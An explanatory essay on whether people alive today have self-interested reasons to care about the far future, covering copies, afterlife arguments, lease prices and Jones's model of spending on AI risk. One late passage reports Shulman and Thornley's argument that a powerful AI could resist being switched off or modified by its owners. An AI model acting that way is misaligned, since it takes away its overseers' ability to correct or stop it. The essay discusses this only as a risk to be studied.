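A computer that can run one simulation of a person can run a second. Philosophers use an older thought experiment to consider whether the second would be worth anything to her. Surgeons divide a woman's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies, producing two people, Lefty and Righty, who both remember her life. If only the left transplant succeeds, it is natural to say that she survives as Lefty. If both succeed, she cannot be identical with two different people. Parfit argued that this does not matter, because her relation to Lefty is exactly what it would have been without Righty. If that relation gives her what matters in survival when only Lefty exists, it still does when both exist, and so does her relation to Righty.

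Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, argue that if a person divides into Lefty and Righty, having two good successors is better for her than having one. They compare three outcomes. In the first, Lefty lives for forty years and there is no Righty. In the second, Lefty lives for forty years and Righty for twenty. In the third, both live for forty. The second is no worse for her than the first, because adding Righty gives her something good and takes nothing away. The third is better for her than the second, because Righty has another twenty good years. The third is therefore better for her than the first.

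This conflicts with the idea that splitting in two is like having an even chance of becoming either person, so that its value is the average of the two lives. Averaging also has odd results. If one copy of her will have a life worth 13, adding two more copies with lives worth 1 each gives an average of 5, while adding a single copy with a life worth −1 gives 6. The average view therefore implies that she should prefer adding one copy who suffers to adding two whose lives are worth living.

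In their later chapter, Gustafsson and Kosonen go further and defend adding up the well-being of all of a person's copies, weighting each copy by the strength of its link to that person. They support this with three prospects for a woman about to upload her mind, in which every year is equally good.

| Prospect | Years the first copy lives | Years the second copy lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | no second copy |
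| A+ | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

A+ is at least as good for her as A, since it only adds a good year for a second copy. B is better for her than A+, because the second copy's two extra years outweigh the first copy's one lost year. So B is better for her than A, which is the right result if six years across two copies count for more than four years in one.

The example does not settle how much a billionth copy would be worth. Suppose she counts the best-off copy fully, the next at 0.9 of its well-being, the next at 0.81, and so on. B is then worth 5.7, A+ 4.9 and A 4, so she agrees with every step of the argument. Yet no number of copies could be worth more than ten times the best one. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out in the earlier paper that their reasoning does not commit them to simply adding up the copies' well-being. But anyone who adopts such a cap has to explain why the hundredth copy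 should count for so little when it is linked to her in the same way as the first.

If she does add without a cap, the value can become enormous, because each copy has the same self-interested reason to make further copies as she had. Suppose every copy makes two more, and each new generation keeps 90% of the psychology of the one before. After fifty generations, each copy's life counts for only about half a per cent of an ordinary life to the original woman, but the copies together count for nearly six trillion ordinary lives. Copying could therefore reach the strong form even though one long simulation could not.

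Everyone else would want computers for their own copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that copies could merge as well as split, by sharing memories from several branches. If people's branches merged and divided often enough, most of what was good for one person would be good for the others too, and they would have less to compete over.

Simple addition also implies that a vast number of copies with lives barely worth living would be better for her than a few with wonderful lives. Critics have long objected that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, implies something similar about populations. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses cases of splitting to argue that person-affecting views face the same kind of problem, unless they give up much of what made them person-affecting.

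### What the strong form assumes

The argument from copies works for simulations only if they are conscious. A program that behaved like her but felt nothing would have no value to her if well-being consists of pleasure and pain. Biological copies, built by a machine from a scan of her body, would avoid this worry, but nobody knows how to make them.

The argument also requires that her relation to a copy contain what matters in survival. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, raises objections to the view that psychological continuity is what matters, including the version that allows it to run backwards as well as forwards in time. Another view is that she must share a stream of consciousness with her successor, which a copy made from a scan probably would not do. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that gradually replacing her brain with silicon parts might keep the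 stream going. On a third view, splitting is death, and *person affecting views may be dominated* concludes that the prospect of copies then changes little.

She may be unsure which of these views is right. Gustafsson and Kosonen would have her weight each view by how likely she thinks it is, though they acknowledge that adding across copies and averaging across them have no common unit of value. If a million happy copies would be a million times as good for her as one, a million miserable copies would be correspondingly bad, and the strong form could hold because she has so much to fear.

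A woman with fifty ordinary years ahead of her needs 500,000 expected years in the far future to reach the strong form. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that uploading will work for her and that all these assumptions are true, she needs 500 billion years of life across her copies in that case, such as five billion copies living a hundred fully weighted years each. Someone who maximizes expected well-being has to let this unlikely outcome determine what is good for them, which seems fanatical to many people. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that anyone who departs from expected utility theory can be led through a series of trades that leaves her worse off, as Ahmed's Alice was. That reply may justify taking small probabilities seriously, but it gives no reason to think that this probability is one in a million rather than one in a trillion. And since one can always imagine more copies to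 make up for a lower probability, hardly any evidence could count against the conclusion.

In a footnote, Gustafsson and Kosonen raise another difficulty, which they call the Prudential Doomsday Argument. Suppose the thirty-year-old gives herself a 1% chance of living for a million years and a 99% chance of living for eighty. A moment picked at random from an eighty-year life has a 37.5% chance of falling in the first thirty years, while for a million-year life the chance is 0.003%. If she should treat her present moment as such a random pick, then being this young is 12,500 times as likely in the short life as in the long one, and her 1% falls to less than one in a million. The million-year life then adds less than one year to her life expectancy. Imagining an even longer life does not help, because its probability falls in proportion as its length grows.

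One reply is that she should treat the present as a random pick from everyone's moments, not only her own. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that this helps only if we already know how long people live on average, which is what is in doubt. A better response may be to stop treating the present as a random pick at all. Everyone who lives for a million years is thirty at some point, and this reasoning would mislead all of them at that age.

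### Waiting to find out

Even if prudential longtermism is true of someone alive today, there may be little for her to do about it yet. She will learn within an ordinary lifespan whether she is going to live much longer. Almost anything she might do now for her well-being at age 900, such as learning a skill or choosing where to live, can wait until she is 200 or 800 and has far better information. Preparing now would take time from what may turn out to be only an ordinary lifespan, and she would lose almost nothing by waiting.

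A selfish person has good reason to put off planning for the year 3000 until she knows more, but she has to stay alive in the meantime. The Effective Altruism Forum post *prudential implications of the most important century* makes this its central point. If AI may bring about radical life extension within the next fifty to a hundred years, extra years of ordinary life are valuable partly because they raise her chance of being alive when it happens.

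Suppose there is a 10% chance that anti-ageing becomes available when she is seventy. At that age she would have fifteen years left without it and about 770 with it. A habit that raises her chance of reaching seventy by one percentage point would then give her about 0.9 more expected years after seventy, six times the 0.15 it would give her if there were no prospect of anti-ageing. She already had reason to exercise and not to smoke, but she now has reason to sacrifice more comfort for the same gain in safety, because most of the expected years she would lose by dying this century come after it.

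How much people would change is less clear. One commenter on the post had once taken this kind of argument very seriously. He decided to put his brain's health first because he thought other organs would be easier to fix, so he ate fewer refined carbohydrates and exercised more. No other measure convinced him, and he later came to care less about his own preservation.

Human extinction is the other exception, because if it comes first there will be no later time at which to act. A 10% chance of anti-ageing raises the thirty-year-old's expected loss from extinction from 50 years to about 122, but she can do very little to prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill's $10,000 gift, which lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, would add about 0.4 seconds to her expected life. If she had the 500,000 expected years that the strong form requires, it would add 26 minutes. The strong form can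 be true of her even if the gift isn't worth $10,000 to her, because prudential longtermism is about how everyone's acts affect her, not only her own.

### What the view recommends

Both impartial and prudential longtermists want humanity to survive, but prudential longtermists also need particular people to survive with it. An impartial longtermist cares little whether the happy people of 2300 were born in 1996 or in 2270, but a woman born in 1996 can enjoy life in 2300 only if she is still alive then. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that longtermists concerned with people's own prospects would fund life-extension research and speed up the technologies that help it.

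The conclusion can also apply to people who aren't egoists. Ordinary morality lets people put family and friends first, so someone who thinks her own chances are poor may still have reason to support the research for her children, who have more years left in which it could succeed. Those who think morality should avoid the strongest complaint anyone could make may also have reason to support it, because the person with the strongest complaint may be someone who narrowly misses living for a thousand years.

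Prudential and impartial longtermists disagree most sharply over AI. Gustafsson and Kosonen think that fast progress in AI plausibly raises the chance of life extension arriving in time for people alive today, and that a prudential longtermist should therefore accept more existential risk from AI than an impartial one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting from the standpoint of people who already exist. An impartial longtermist can regard fifty years of extra caution as a small sacrifice for a safer future because later people will still get to live in it, but many people alive today would be dead by then.

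This reason for haste depends on AI being the quickest way to extend life. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, people alive today could wait much longer for safer AI, and they would have more years to lose in an AI catastrophe.

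## Can what happens after your death matter to your own life?

If life extension fails, the thirty-year-old will probably die in the 2070s. She can then have a stake in the year 3000 only if events after her death can be good or bad for her, and many people think they can't. Events in 2200 won't give her pleasure or pain, so they seem unable to make her life better or worse. *Climate Change and the Extended Self* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of an eighty-year-old who may see little reason to care about the worst of rising sea levels because she won't be around for it. In their case for prudential longtermism, Gustafsson and Kosonen similarly assume that the far future can affect a living person's well-being only through someone who exists then and for whom she is justified in having self-interested concern, such as her older self or a copy.

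### What each theory of well-being implies

Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a person in themselves, implies that what happens after your death can't matter to your own life. A hedonist can still enjoy the thought that humanity will flourish after her death, but a false belief would please her as much as a true one. If the far future worries her, she can avoid reading about it, which costs less than paying to protect it.

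On a desire theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. Many people accept something like this about the living. If a man's friends secretly despise him for forty years and he never finds out, his life seems to have gone worse than he believed. Likewise, a novelist who wants readers for her last book may get what she wanted even if they come only after her death.

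The usual objection is that after someone dies, there is nobody left to benefit. A desire theorist can answer that the person who benefits is the novelist when she was alive. If someone buys a house in 2026 and a flood destroys it in 2040, the purchase turns out to have been a bad one, although the flood changes nothing that happened in 2026. In the same way, later readers can make it true that the novelist's last years of work were a success.

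A harder problem is that people have many desires that aren't about their own lives. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, wanting him to be cured, and never seeing him again. If the stranger recovers, it is implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit therefore considered a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, someone who idly wishes for humanity to exist in the year 3000 doesn't benefit if it does. But if she has spent her career trying to bring this about, her success or failure may affect how well her life went.

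Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas became a foundation of genetics only after he died. If achievement is good for a person whether or not he wants it, this later success made Mendel's life better, though he could not have known it. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, still finds something tragic in success that comes too late for the person who achieved it to see.

On the more plausible versions of these views, a person's stake in what happens after her death depends on what she has set out to do, so someone whose plans all end with her death has no stake in it.

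### Scheffler's two disasters

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that almost everyone has plans that reach beyond their own death. In *The Afterlife*, a series of lectures at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In his first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks few people would respond with "So what?" (quoted by the IEET).

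One explanation is that the asteroid would kill your children and friends. The second thought experiment rules this out by supposing that humanity becomes infertile, so everyone now alive lives out a normal life but nobody comes after them. In an interview in Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler observes that we find it unremarkable that everyone now alive will die. We would not find it unremarkable if we thought no more people would be born.

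Scheffler infers that many of our activities would lose their value for us if we had no successors. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he lists medical research, political activism, institutional reform and protecting the environment, and more tentatively music, history, theoretical physics and even the pleasures of food, drink and sex. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler (2017) concludes that the existence of later people, even complete strangers, matters more to us in some ways than our own survival.

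The inference is strongest for work that takes a long time to produce results. If a cancer treatment is sixty years away, an infertile world will have few patients left to receive it. The inference is much weaker for activities like eating dinner. Scheffler writes that we cannot be confident that an infertile world would contain anything we would count as a good life, but the reviewer of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Metapsychology* replies that this uncertainty is not evidence for his view. Scheffler calls the lectures "exploratory and speculative". The comparison with our own survival is also shaky, because people have had their whole lives to get used to the fact that they will die, but would have only just learned that humanity was ending.

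In both stories, people are harmed partly by knowing what is coming. Suppose nobody detects the asteroid. The cancer researcher has a contented career and dies believing her work will save lives. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing. She has lost something only if her work's failure was bad for her even though she never knew about it.

### Is this self-interest?

Scheffler denies that he is appealing to self-interest. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he gives four kinds of reason to care about later people. His "reasons of interest" arise because the value of our activities depends on humanity's survival. Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself. Reasons of valuation come from our attachment to things like friendship, singing and jokes, which would disappear if humanity did. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later people depend on what we do, and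 the value of our lives depends on their existence.

The first kind looks self-interested. A woman wants a worthwhile life, which requires successors, so she has reason to want successors. Scheffler considers this a misreading. He argues that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they matter to us, and that this interest is not the only reason they matter.

Hilary Greaves, who wrote *The case for strong longtermism* with MacAskill, reviewed the book. She agrees that the self-interested reading would be "somewhat grotesque", because a person would be protecting the happiness of quadrillions of people in order to feel better about her own life. But she argues that Scheffler's alternative makes reasons of interest redundant. They repeat the reasons of love and valuation if the basic fact is that later people matter *to us*, and the ordinary impartial argument if the basic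 fact is simply that later people matter. Only the self-interested reading would supply an independent reason, and Greaves allows that it might help to motivate people who are not much moved by morality.

A rational egoist need not mind being grotesque. Scheffler's reply causes her more trouble, because it makes her stake in the future depend on caring about others. A researcher who wanted to help patients would find that her work had lost its point in an infertile world, while a colleague who works only for the salary would lose nothing as long as someone kept paying him. Greaves similarly complains that appeals to love and valuation describe how people already care about the future without showing why they should. Someone who does not love humanity can accept that description of everyone else without changing how they act.

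Greaves also doubts that having successors makes our lives better, even when we care about them. It may be true only that, if later people are going to exist, we live better by doing something for them. Similarly, a father's life may go better if he looks after his children well, but it doesn't follow that it would have gone worse if he had never had any. If only this weaker claim is true, people in an infertile world could turn to other things and live about as well. Greaves adds that wanting future people to need us is common but perhaps not healthy, and that we might do better to appreciate what is valuable here and now.

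Even if Scheffler is right about the value of our activities, what a person loses if humanity dies out after her death cannot exceed the worth of her own life and work, however many people would have lived later. Suppose the thirty-year-old's remaining fifty years would be worth only half as much to her without successors. If extinction came just after her death, she would lose the equivalent of 25 years. Greaves and MacAskill's $10,000 gift would be worth about 0.08 seconds of life to her.

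### How many generations?

Most of the projects on Scheffler's list need successors for decades or centuries. Hardly anyone thinks medical research is pointless because the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. Scheffler writes that we know humanity won't exist forever, and most of us take for granted only that it will survive "at least for a while" after us.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks our concern runs out fairly soon. *Now at last* (2016), a blog post, quotes his remark that as he looks far enough ahead, his regret at missing the future "declines into indifference", and adds that he finds it hard to think about people only a couple of generations away. The post sides with Scheffler, who believes people can't keep this attitude once they reflect on a world about to end. Kitcher and Scheffler could both be right if we need somebody to come after us but have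 no particular interest in who is alive much later.

Suppose that one disaster would end humanity in 2100 and another in 3000, and that everything the thirty-year-old works for will have succeeded or failed by 2200. The first disaster would ruin her projects, and the second would not affect them. For a longtermist who thinks humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the two are almost equally bad, because nine centuries is tiny compared with what is lost either way. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023), which disputes Scheffler's argument, says that if the argument were sound it would support "at least a limited form of ethical longtermism". The limit would be strict for a self-interested person, though less so for someone whose lifelong ambition is that people should one day settle other stars. Few people have built their lives around an aim like that.

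### Would the far future give her life meaning?

Riedener's argument suggests that she would be making a poor choice if she adopted such an aim in the hope of a more meaningful life. He argues against the moral premise that we should care as much about people in the very distant future as about our contemporaries, but he relies on authenticity and meaning, which a self-interested person may also want.

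He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods, such as friendship, achievement and virtue. He also assumes that people a million years from now will live in ways we cannot imagine. They might sense magnetic fields, for instance, and enjoy an art form in which performers move magnets around them.

Riedener describes Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and doubts that she understands the philosophy. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts for something whose value she doesn't appreciate. According to Riedener, someone who works for the good of people a million years away is in a worse position than Leah. That person could not appreciate, say, their magnet performances, and doesn't even know whether there will be any. He or she can aim only at "whatever will be good for them". A donor to Oxfam doesn't know whom she will help either, but she knows roughly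 what makes their lives good.

Riedener's argument about meaning starts with Egan, who donates sperm, and Djamila, who uses it to have a daughter and raises her alone. The daughter has a happy life, and at fifty she finds Egan, who claims that her life gives as much meaning to his own as to Djamila's. That seems wrong even if he could have predicted how well she would turn out. According to Riedener, the daughter's friendships and convictions express Djamila's care and character, while for Egan they are nearly accidental. Someone who invests in AI safety today and so contributes to a marvellous life in a million years is in a position like Egan's, with countless other causes between her investment and that life. Riedener compares her to a Neanderthal who claims that our enjoyment of classical music gives as much meaning to his life as his own children's happiness did.

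Riedener accepts that the argument depends on his assumptions. If hedonism were true, we could care authentically about far-future pleasure without knowing what people will take pleasure in. Even on an objective-list theory, some goods look durable, since our descendants are unlikely to prefer loneliness or fear. Riedener considers a version of this reply, that we can at least care about future art or friendship in general. He thinks this would still be inauthentic, like promoting Schoenberg's music just because you care about art, even though you find his music unnerving.

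The argument about meaning is less convincing where the aim is to prevent extinction. A surgeon who saves a child's life has no influence on the friends the child will make, but saving her surely gives meaning to the surgeon's life, because the child's survival expresses the surgeon's skill and concern. Someone who helps to avert a catastrophe could say the same about the survivors. But that success is complete within her own century or soon after, and the people of the year one million would add little to it.

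An altruist might object that even if far-future people counted for a hundred thousand times less than our contemporaries, there could be enough of them to outweigh our contemporaries in every decision. Riedener replies that contemporaries must sometimes take priority no matter how many future people are at stake, because a life devoted wholly to the far future would be too alienated for morality to demand. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now. A self-interested person doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a larger future population doesn't make her own life proportionally more meaningful.

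### Children and grandchildren

Caring about a child for her own sake is altruism, but raising her is also one of the longest projects in a parent's life. Parfit imagined an exiled father who never learns that his children's lives have gone badly, partly because of how he raised them. If this makes his own life less successful, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also do so if the children's troubles began after his death.

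This concern usually fades down the generations. If it followed genetic relatedness, it would halve each time, so a grandchild would count for a quarter as much as oneself, and a descendant ten generations on, born around 2300, for about a thousandth. But the number of descendants may grow as fast as the concern for each one shrinks. If everyone in the family had two children, the thirty-year-old would have 1,024 descendants in that tenth generation, and together they would count for as much as her own two children, though few people care nearly that much about strangers in 2300.

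By the year 3000, the same doubling would give her more than eight billion descendants, about today's world population. Family lines would have merged long before then, so she would probably be an ancestor of most people or of nobody. Caring about her descendants would by then be much the same as caring about everyone.

Riedener discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's proposal that a whole generation may care less about later generations the more distantly related they are. He objects that every descendant is at least as closely related to you as an unrelated contemporary is, so kinship alone cannot justify caring less about descendants than about that stranger. This matters to altruists, who care a good deal about strangers, but a parent who gives strangers no weight can still let her concern for her descendants fall almost to nothing.

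### Selling to the next generation

Someone who cares about nothing after her death may still own things that will outlast her. Suppose she sells her house at seventy to a man of thirty. He will pay less if he expects the sea to flood it in forty years, and he will also consider what his own buyer will pay. So the price she gets depends on what people expect to happen to the house even after she and the buyer are both dead.

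Economists can use leases in England, Wales and Singapore to measure how far ahead home buyers look. A freeholder owns a home forever, while a leaseholder pays up front to own it for a fixed term, after which it goes back to the freeholder. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compared the sale prices of freeholds and leaseholds on otherwise similar homes.

| Length of lease | Price compared with a freehold |
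|---|---|
| 100 years | 10–15% lower |
| 125 to 150 years | 5–8% lower |
| More than 700 years | no difference |

The gap is what buyers pay now to use the home after the lease would have ended. In the simplest model it equals e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*), where *r* is the yearly rate at which buyers discount future rent, *g* is the growth of rents and *T* is the length of the lease. With *r* at 6.5% and *g* at 2%, the gap for a 100-year lease would be only about 1%. The gap in the data is much larger, and Giglio and colleagues infer from it that buyers discount rent more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

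Similar homes rented for the same amount whatever the length of the lease, which counts against the idea that shorter leases sell for less because the homes are worse or the contracts more restrictive. Very long leases also did not sell at a discount, as they would have if buyers simply disliked leasehold contracts.

Years more than a century away account for £30,000 to £45,000 of the price of a £300,000 freehold flat. An entirely selfish owner would lose that money if buyers came to believe that the building would be worthless in 100 years. Her stake in the more distant future is much smaller. If *r* − *g* stays at 2%, everything more than 700 years away accounts for about 25 pence of the price, and everything after the year 3000 for about a tenth of a penny. The price also reflects only what later residents will pay for the flat, which may have little to do with how well they live.

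*The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (Karp and Rezai 2012) shows how asset prices could lead selfish people to protect the environment. In its model, everyone lives for two periods and cares only about their own lifetime. The old own all the capital and sell it to the young. A tax that protects a natural resource lowers wages and income now, but it makes capital more productive later, so the young pay more for it. The old therefore gain even though the improvement comes after their deaths. The young lose, so the old have to compensate them with a larger share of the tax revenue. With that payment, every generation can be better off, and the main conflict is between the old and the young who are alive when the tax begins.

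The mechanism works only if assets last, because the old would have nothing to sell if capital wore out completely within a generation. Karp and Rezai suggest that as much as 90% of capital may be replaced over 35 years, but they report from further work that the effect still holds at that rate.

Climate policy can also lower asset prices. Karp, Peri and Rezai (2021), in *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy*, point out that cutting emissions lowers income today, which leaves people with less to spend on assets. The overall effect on prices depends on how willing people are to shift their spending between years, and prices fall if that willingness is at the level climate economists usually assume. In the published version, *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy*, Karp, Peri and Rezai (2024) find that asset prices have only a small effect on emissions, and that young people's concern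 for their own later consumption does much more to reduce them. Even where a policy would raise asset prices, a single owner cutting her own emissions would not, so she has a selfish reason to support a rule that binds everyone but hardly any to cut emissions alone.

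## What is a lower risk of dying from AI worth to people alive now?

The thirty-year-old has a stake in AI risk even without a very long life or a legacy, because a disaster could happen in her lifetime. If AI kills her at forty, she loses the forty or so years she would probably have had left. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and several economists and philosophers have applied that price to AI risk.

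### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total people will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 of pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

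Researchers can estimate what a lower risk of dying is worth to people by asking what they would pay for it or by studying their choices. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give examples such as what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay workers get for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to use surveys. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

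An agency considering a new road barrier multiplies the number of deaths it expects the barrier to prevent by this figure and compares the result with the cost. It also discounts later benefits, usually by between 2% and 7% a year. Officials justify these rates partly by people's pure time preference, which Sidgwick thought irrational.

### From road safety to AI

Jones uses a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. But the $100,000 covers the rest of her life, so she could spread the payment over twenty years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per head. A programme that removed only half the risk would be worth $50,000 to her.

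He compares this with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests similar spending could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

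The comparison has other weaknesses. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But nobody can keep the benefit of preventing extinction to themselves. The 0.3% also measures how deadly the disease was, not how many deaths Americans prevented by giving up output, so the two numbers don't show what they paid per life saved.

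### The model

Jones then asks how much a society should spend if it wants to do as well as possible for its present members. His model has one decision-maker, who stands for everyone. She has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period, which he sets at ten years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*). If it doesn't, she goes on to enjoy a future worth *V*. She chooses *x* to maximize

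*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being she gets from consumption and *β* is the discount on the future. She should keep spending until the last dollar would do her as much good as consumption as it does by making her more likely to survive.

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire output would remove half of this removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Each further year's output would remove half of the removable risk that remains, so after *k* years' worth of output the total risk would be 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*k*.

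The decision-maker is about forty and has forty years left, which are worth $10 million in total. The danger comes in ten years, when she will have thirty years left, so her remaining life will be worth $7.5 million. She discounts the future by 1% a year, which reduces this to about $6.8 million. The model gives no weight to anyone born later.

| Assumption that differs from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
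|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk reach 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These percentages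 depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP is justified. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

### Ten years of spending

The results look too high even if one accepts every input. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of output for ten years, which adds up to about $134,000 per person. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At $7.5 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000.

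The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model uses all ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but it measures the value of life in years of consumption and subtracts only one year of the spending. If all ten years count as a cost and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP. The claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios therefore holds only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed or the spending works better.

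A smaller programme is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. That is about $290 per American each year, or $2,900 over ten years. At $7.5 million a life, the ten years of spending would be worth it if it cut each person's risk of dying from AI by 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%.

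### Whose self-interest?

Jones calls his calculation selfish, but the decision-maker in the model represents the whole living population. When she spends more, everyone does, and their combined spending lowers the risk. An individual who spent 1% of her income while nobody else contributed would barely reduce her own risk.

A population can therefore use the calculation to decide what to do jointly for its own benefit. A self-interested voter can use it to decide whether to support a tax that everyone has to pay, but she would have to adjust it for her age. An eighty-year-old has fewer years to lose than the average American and would gain less from the same tax.

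### How large is the risk?

The baseline risk of 1% is a deliberately cautious assumption. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10%.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists several biases that may have affected the survey answers, including overconfidence, the framing of the questions and a tendency to pull probabilities towards the middle of the scale. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Shulman and Thornley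 say that small changes of wording in an earlier survey changed the answers by an implausible amount. In a 2022 survey they cite, the median of 5% covered both extinction and the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. People might survive disempowerment, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure what they would lose by it.

In the 2025 update of their chapter, Shulman and Thornley rely on Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. Ord put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50% and the chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives at 20%, then multiplied the two. Shulman and Thornley say their own estimate is close to his. Spread evenly over ten decades, his 10% comes to about 1% a decade, the same as the baseline in Jones's model. They acknowledge that the risk may not be spread evenly, and that the time when AI is most dangerous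 could be more than a decade away.

Some experts' estimates are far lower. According to Chevalier, the lowest estimates of AI extinction risk are similar to the risk from asteroids. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid impact that could collapse civilization at 1 in 700,000. At that level of risk, the best amount to spend would be zero even in the original version of Jones's model. Jones told Gilson in January 2026 that "we don't quite know what the risk is". All these estimates are judgements, because there has never been an AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

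The economist Joshua Gans doubts the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. He argues that people won't threaten something that makes them so much money. They would have a reason to shut AI down, and it would have a reason to fear them, only if it lost its economic value. He still takes the risk seriously, but he thinks people who misuse AI deserve more attention, since they could do harm well before any superintelligence exists.

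His reply addresses only one way AI could cause disaster. A company can value an AI system highly and still want to modify or replace it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a powerful system with almost any goal could learn that being switched off or modified would stop it from achieving that goal. It would then have a reason to resist its owners even while earning them money. Jones's calculation also includes the misuse that worries Gans, such as criminals using AI to design a virus.

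### Small risks and large ones

The workers in the wage studies face risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the risk from AI might be a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. As she pays more, she gives up things that matter more to her, so she will pay less for each further reduction in risk.

Jones's model allows for some of this. In the baseline, a decision-maker who gives up 15.8% of her income values a further dollar of consumption about 41% more, which limits what she will spend. But the $10 million is still based on familiar risks that workers chose to take, and people may feel differently about a danger that others impose on them. Shulman and Thornley think the true value could be higher for some catastrophes, because dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic may be worse than dying in an accident.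 The US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths for the same reason.

Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier notes that to use the standard figures, Jones has to assume that the cost of losing everyone equals the sum of the costs of losing each person. A purely self-interested person would have no objection to this assumption, because her own death is equally bad for her whether or not others survive. Most people would reject it, since they also care about their children and about whether anyone comes after them.

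### What would the money buy?

Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars lowers the risk from AI. Jones assumes that spending a year's entire output would remove half of the removable risk, but no experiment or historical record supports that number. Lashkari suggests that an economist who dislikes ambiguity might choose whichever policy does best under the worst plausible assumptions, but doesn't say which policy that would be. The economist would spend more if the worst case is a very high risk, but nothing if it is that safety research doesn't work.

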